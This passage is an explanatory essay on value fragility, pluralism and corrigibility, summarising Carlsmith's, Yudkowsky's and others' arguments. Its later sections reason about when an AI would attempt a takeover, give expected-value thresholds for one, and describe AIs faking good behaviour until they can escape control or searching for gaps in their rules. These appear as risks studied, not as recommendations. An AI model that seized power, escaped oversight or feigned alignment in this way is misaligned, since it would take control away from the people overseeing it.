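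No one has reflected for very long either, so similar values today are weak evidence that people would agree after much more reflection. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together whichever way they go, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill picture reflection as at least partly a random walk of this kind.

How much this matters depends on whether anything pulls the walkers together. In a simple model, two people start at the same point on a line, and each step of reflection moves each of them by a random amount, typically one unit. After 100 steps they are typically about 14 units apart, and after 10,000 steps about 141. If shared psychology also pulls each of them 1% of the way back towards the starting point at every step, they are typically about 9 units apart after 100 steps, and only 10 after 10,000. The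 two cases look much the same early on, so we can't tell which one we are in from agreement among people who have barely begun to reflect. Even with the pull, a permanent gap remains, and it could still cause a serious loss if value is fragile enough.

Moral realists can say that moral truth would lead people to converge. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that the truth might be so strange or demanding that people would avoid learning it, or would learn it and not act on it. Anti-realists have less reason to expect convergence. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences were best, out of a vast range that includes kinds nobody has ever had. They would also need to reflect in the same way, but one might give more weight to intuitions and the other to simplicity, and one might be willing to change his values much more. They might still disagree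 after superintelligent advisers corrected their factual mistakes, because on the anti-realist view there is no fact about which way of reflecting is right.

This is a strong case against exact agreement, though it rests on counting the places where people could diverge, not on evidence of what happens when they reflect. Moorhouse and MacAskill also set a high bar for a good future, building on an earlier essay in their series which argues that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. Someone who rejects that premise can accept their whole argument about divergence and still expect futures shaped by other people's values to be good.

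Perhaps people need to agree on only some things. The essay *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* expects a lot of convergence on whether slavery is wrong and less on whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla, where individuals can choose for themselves. Letting people choose probably does resolve many disagreements. It doesn't resolve disagreements between utilitarians about what perfect pleasure is, even though these look like matters of taste, because each utilitarian wants to fill the universe with his own favourite.

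### Caring about what other people want

People could also be safe under one another's values without sharing them. A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested that part of what I want may be for you to get what *you* want. If so, pushing my values to the extreme also promotes yours.

How much this helps depends on how strong the concern is and how satisfaction grows with resources. Suppose Ann controls all the galaxies and cares a tenth as much about Ben's satisfaction as about her own. If each person's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their share, so that every doubling adds the same amount, Ann does best by giving Ben one eleventh of the galaxies. If satisfaction rises in direct proportion to the share, she does best by giving him nothing, even though she cares about him just as much.

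Carlsmith also thinks that this kind of niceness can make value fragility false, but he noted similar limits. He might wish every ant well and still never act on it because other things matter more to him. Ann also has to know what Ben wants. A commenter pointed out that, in circumstances far from ordinary life, her idea of satisfying Ben's values may differ greatly from his, which brings back the original problem. And her concern for Ben has to survive her own reflection, which the reader who proposed the idea thought plausible, at least in the right person.

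### How bad would other people's futures be?

Carlsmith doesn't think most people are paperclippers to one another. He expects that a great many humans, given complete power, would do far better than a paperclipper, because they would not kill everyone and would make the future a nice place to live. He later tried to imagine the futures that various people would choose after reflection. He admitted that his picture was hazy, but said he wouldn't be surprised if those futures were pretty great by his standards.

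A future could be much better than one full of paperclips and still fall far short of what was possible. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be, and now puts it at 5% to 10%. That would be an enormous loss, but the even deeper atheist needs a different claim, that everyone else's ideal future is worth almost nothing.

If Carlsmith's hunch about people is right, the reason matters for AI. Other people's futures might be good because human values converge on reflection, in which case we would learn little about minds that don't start with human values. But if those futures would be good even though human values stay different, then value is less fragile than the argument requires, and an AI whose values differ from ours about as much as our neighbours' do might not be so dangerous.

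## Who can be trusted with how much power

Other people's ideal futures are a danger only if one of those people gets the power to bring theirs about. The comparison between humans and paperclippers depends on imagining a person who becomes superintelligent, takes control of everything within reach and optimizes it with nobody able to object. Carlsmith thinks much of the fear comes from imagining anyone, human or AI, with that much power. People have managed to live together without sharing a single utility function. Shared norms helped, but so did courts, elections and rival centres of power, which mean we mostly don't have to rely on how our neighbours would use absolute power. On this view, alignment is partly a problem about the balance of power.

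Carlsmith doesn't present this as very comforting, because AI might destroy the balance. Checks among humans work partly because nobody is strong enough to defeat everybody else, and a superintelligent AI might be. But this change of view affects what we should ask of an AI. Hardly anyone would be safe as the unchecked ruler of the universe, so we may still be able to live alongside an AI that wouldn't be safe in that position either.

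### Many AIs instead of one

Carlsmith disagrees with people who think the danger goes away if many AIs with different values share power and none dominates. He says it depends on what the AIs want. If one wants staples and another wants thumbtacks, they may fight or trade, but either way the universe ends up filled with staples, thumbtacks or both. If value is as fragile as claimed, adding more AIs also does little to make it likely that one of them shares our values. He compares it to throwing more badly aimed darts at a tiny target. Giving the AIs complicated values doesn't help much either, since ours are a small part of an enormous range of complicated values.

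Yudkowsky also expects that powerful AIs could make deals with one another but would have no reason to include humans, who would have nothing to trade and no way to defend themselves. Carlsmith notes that people dispute parts of this, such as whether AIs would band together and whether they might be nice enough to leave humans a small share. But he is sympathetic to the general point, because people who depend entirely on agents indifferent to them should not expect good treatment. He concludes that what is good needs enough power to protect itself but doesn't need to rule.

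Later in 2024, he considered a harder case, in which many agents shape the future and none of them has your values. Most people intuitively think this is still better than a single ruler with the wrong values, and he looked for a reason why. Perhaps competition stops each agent from pushing its values to the extreme, where the worst divergence happens. But he couldn't think of a convincing example, and an agent with rivals can still pursue its values as far as its situation allows. Or perhaps agents who constantly have to deal with one another produce something healthier than any of them would produce alone, as in an ecosystem. He thought this idea was worth exploring but couldn't say why the result would be better by the standards of someone left out of it.

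There are also reasons to expect that plurality wouldn't help. Sophisticated agents might bargain to combine their values into a single set and then act as one agent. Or they might divide up the universe and each optimize their own part as intensely as a lone ruler would. Neither outcome is certain, but anyone who favours plurality needs to explain why they wouldn't happen, and Carlsmith did not find an explanation.

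### Being included without being in charge

Plurality is easier to defend when everyone's values get some share of the future. Suppose each person in the world is entirely selfish and wants only enough to eat. Nobody could trust anybody else as dictator, because a selfish dictator would have no reason to feed the rest. But an AI that fed everyone would satisfy them all, because what it wanted would include what each of them wanted. None of them would need to control it, even though its values would differ from each of theirs.

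This stops working if people always want more. If each of 8 billion people wants as much food as the universe can produce, an equal division gives each of them one eight-billionth of what they would get as dictator. Someone whose satisfaction rises in direct proportion to resources would be indifferent between that share and a one in 8 billion chance of getting everything. If the odds were any better, and fighting had no other downside, they would rather fight. People who are content with enough food would gain nothing by fighting.

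The same reasoning applies to an AI deciding whether to seize power. In his 2024 notes, Carlsmith pointed out that value fragility applies to the AI's values as well as to ours, so the AI may have little to gain from a future that humans control. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI and a failed one is worth 0. If life under human control is also worth 0 to it, any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile. If a credible promise of a share in the future makes cooperation worth 0.9, the AI should attempt a takeover only when its chance of success is above 90%.

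Sharing power can therefore make conflict less likely even if it doesn't change anyone's values. But it gives little protection against an AI that is certain to win. An AI that already gets 99% of what it wants would still take over for the last 1%, unless it objected to taking over or to something it would have to do to do so. Carlsmith observes that this applies even to AIs with very good values.

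### Are more people a threat too?

A reader of the fifth essay objected that if adding powerful agents with different values makes our situation worse, population growth must be bad for us too, because every new person has somewhat different values and reduces everyone else's share of power. Yet the reader doubted that life would be better, even from a selfish point of view, in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. The reader also imagined 8 billion humans living alongside 8 billion slightly smarter AIs, each nine times as powerful as a human. The AIs would hold 90% of the power, but the reader saw no reason to think this world would be worse, provided that the AIs were not warlike, were part of our culture and did not form a coalition against us.

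Another reader replied that everyday life is not extreme optimization. Alice and Bob might each be horrified by what the other would do with all the galaxies, but Alice's ordinary choices don't usually make Bob worse off. Both want the atmosphere to keep its oxygen, and most people care about others at least a little. Population growth would be frightening if every new person would lie and steal whenever they could get away with it. The first reader answered that mostly selfish people still trade and obey the law because doing so benefits them, and that selfish AIs might do the same.

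The two sides are partly talking about different things. If the population grows tenfold and the economy grows fifteenfold, the average person's share falls to a tenth of what it was, but she has one and a half times as much as before. This is good for her if she wants food, medicine and a comfortable house. But the number of galaxies within reach doesn't grow with the population, so someone who wants to fill as many of them as possible will care about her share. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that any agent with different values is a threat, but it doesn't cover what happens when such agents compete for everything there is. It also relies on trade, which protects people only while they have something to sell and can keep what they are paid.

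### Aligned with whom?

People who hear that AI should be aligned with human values often ask whose values those are. Carlsmith describes how this question frustrates people who share Yudkowsky's fears, because they have just warned that everyone is about to die and the listener wants to discuss which humans should be in charge afterwards. He agrees that people should sometimes put their disagreements aside, and that nobody should behave like Queen Cersei in *Game of Thrones*, who stays behind to make sure her family keeps the throne while an army of the dead marches on the living.

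He still thinks the question is worth asking. Humans have long experience of living with people whose values they don't share, and people can forget this when arguments about AI become very abstract. Also, anyone who describes AIs as the army of the dead has already assumed much of what Hanson disputes.

Survival is a good thing to work on first, since nearly everyone has an interest in it. But if the plan for surviving is to build an AI that will rule forever, people have to settle whose values it gets before they turn it on. They can put off much of that argument if the AI leaves humans able to change their minds.

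### People who like paperclips

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith looks for guidance in the norms that people with different values already live by. He points out how much Clippy, the paperclipper, resembles a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of happiness. Human bodies are not the most efficient way to turn atoms into pleasure, so a utilitarian with enough power would also have a reason to take us apart. Even an agent that wants to fill the universe with something better than paperclips is therefore safe for people only if it also gives some weight to what they want. Yudkowsky agrees that humans can be nice in this way, but he thinks niceness is peculiar to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and won't appear in AIs by default.

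Carlsmith then imagines a group of people whose great love is paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, and they keep stacks of paperclip boxes in their backyards. By ordinary liberal standards, this is their own business, like collecting stamps. They are also cleverer and better organized than everyone else, and over time they honestly earn most of the world's wealth and influence. They still respect everyone's rights and leave plenty of room for people to pursue other things, but they turn most of the future's resources into paperclips.

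In Carlsmith's view, this would be a catastrophic waste, but very different from killing everyone and taking their property. Force is a proper response to murder and theft, but distant galaxies don't belong to us, and losing a fair competition for them doesn't justify violence. People who talk only about AIs with "the wrong values" fail to distinguish these two dangers. Liberal tolerance doesn't extend to torturing people in one's own backyard, and Carlsmith would give digital minds the same protection.

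The example assumes that the paperclip lovers will keep respecting other people's rights when they no longer need to. Whether AIs would do the same is one of the main things in doubt, and Carlsmith stresses that he is not predicting that misaligned AIs will resemble the paperclip lovers. He does establish that a difference in values is not by itself a reason to treat someone as an enemy.

Carlsmith applies this to Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky thought the programmers should include everyone's wishes, partly to be fair and partly to avoid being jerks. Carlsmith asks why only humans should be included if by then we share the world with AIs whose interests matter morally. Excluding them because they aren't human would be prejudice, and excluding them because their values differ from ours would also justify excluding many humans, and eventually everyone but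 the programmers. In 2008, Yudkowsky advised against creating such minds until we are much better prepared. Carlsmith agrees but worries that people will create them anyway.

The last essay of the series adds more about attitude than about how to divide power. Carlsmith describes the usual account of AI risk as "a story of war, and of tyranny", in which every agent that becomes strong enough tries to get rid of the others. He accepts that some wars are worth fighting, but says he has been trying to sow seeds of peace. He also admits that he has left many of the hardest questions unanswered. In his Stanford lecture, he warned against rejecting the case for AI risk merely because someone could use it to justify grabbing power, since the case could still be true.

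### Sovereign AIs and corrigible AIs

Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025) discusses the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. He was about to join the AI company Anthropic and wrote that he was speaking only for himself. He reconstructs their central argument as saying that today's training methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives, that the world such an AI most wants will be worthless to us, and that a superintelligent one will be able to create that world. He sees this as a version of the older argument from value fragility, with "strange" in place of "not exactly right".

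For the essay, Carlsmith grants that value is fragile when an AI optimizes extremely hard for long-term goals. He concludes that present methods can't produce a *sovereign AI*, one we could trust to optimize the future without accepting human correction. But he doesn't think anyone should try to build one. He thinks even an AI with perfect values would probably take over the world, since it could do more good that way, and he wants AIs that don't take over at all.

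His alternative is a *corrigible AI*, which has imperfect values but is still safe. In a December 2025 talk, when he was working at Anthropic, Carlsmith distinguished several meanings of "corrigible". Some people mean any useful AI that is safe without being fit to rule, others mean one that lets people correct it or shut it down, and others mean one that is perfectly obedient, like a butler. He saw advantages in an AI that acts as a conscientious objector, refusing to take part in something terrible but not resisting if people then retrain it or turn it off.

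Carlsmith thinks corrigibility tolerates more error mainly because of how an agent uses its values. An honest person refuses to lie now even if she foresees that refusing will lead her to tell five lies later. She judges the action in front of her and isn't trying to minimize the number of lies in the world. Carlsmith wants AIs to refuse to seize power in the same way. An AI that cares about "schmonesty", which differs from honesty only in some odd cases, may still refuse all the lies that matter. He compares this to recognizing cats in unfamiliar photographs, which doesn't require the exact human concept of a cat. Designing the most catlike image possible requires a much closer match to that concept.

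Carlsmith asks for an argument that corrigibility is fragile, to go with the argument that value is fragile. It would have to show that slightly different rules for choosing actions, which produce the same behaviour in training, will probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power later, not just to odd behaviour in some situations.

### Whether such an AI would stay safe

According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer corrigible AI as a near-term goal, but they expect the attempt to fail. An AI with many drives will probably have at least one that it can always satisfy a little better with more matter and energy. A superintelligent AI would also constantly face situations unlike those in its training, because it would have so many more options. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky as saying that their book doesn't rely heavily on value fragility because current methods are too poor to produce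 an AI whose values are only slightly wrong.

Carlsmith answers that wanting more resources is not enough to make an AI attempt a takeover, because it may also dislike what it would have to do or fear the consequences of failure. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares tend to assume that taking over would have almost no downside for the AI. That may be true of a vastly superior AI, but his hopes rest on less powerful ones, which people can still restrict and test. If those AIs follow instructions about as reliably as the models of 2025 did, he thinks they could do much of the work of making their successors safe.

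Carlsmith concedes, however, that people will want AIs that pursue long-term results, such as making money over ten years, and that rules against lying or resisting shutdown will get in the way. An AI that searches hard enough may find a harmful plan that its rules don't forbid. This weakens the comparison with recognizing cats, because an ordinary photograph was not chosen to fool the classifier, whereas a planner looking for a way around a rule will find exactly the cases where the rule is slightly wrong. Carlsmith acknowledges that small errors are dangerous when a rule has to restrain some other optimization. He hopes that an AI whose long-term aims come only from its instructions will be less of a problem, because if its understanding of the instructions fails, its pursuit of the aims may fail too.

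Good behaviour in tests may also be misleading. One reader pointed out that an AI which cares only about reward would work well until it could escape control. Carlsmith shares the worry that an AI might fake good behaviour, and says developers would have to rule this out before trusting their tests. At the December talk, a questioner described a company that invents a new kind of AI during a race with China and has two months to make it safe before putting it in charge of research. Carlsmith agreed that safety methods developed for the old kind might not work on the new one. In his essay, he calls relying on powerful AIs with strange motives extremely dangerous and writes that "we should be trying extremely hard not to bet on it."

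Even if corrigibility works, somebody has to give the instructions. A person with sole command of an obedient superintelligence would be very close to the dictator Carlsmith warns about in the fifth essay, and he said in the talk that making anyone dictator of the universe, human or AI, is "a dicey game". An AI that acted as a conscientious objector would offer some protection, but a determined owner could retrain it until it stopped objecting. Some people therefore argue that the world will never be stable without either a benevolent AI ruler or enforced limits on AI development, because sooner or later someone will build a sovereign AI to impose their own values. Carlsmith thinks nobody has adequately defended this claim. If it is true, he would ask corrigible AIs to help find a solution, and he accepts that minimal enforced limits might be part of it, despite their serious risks.
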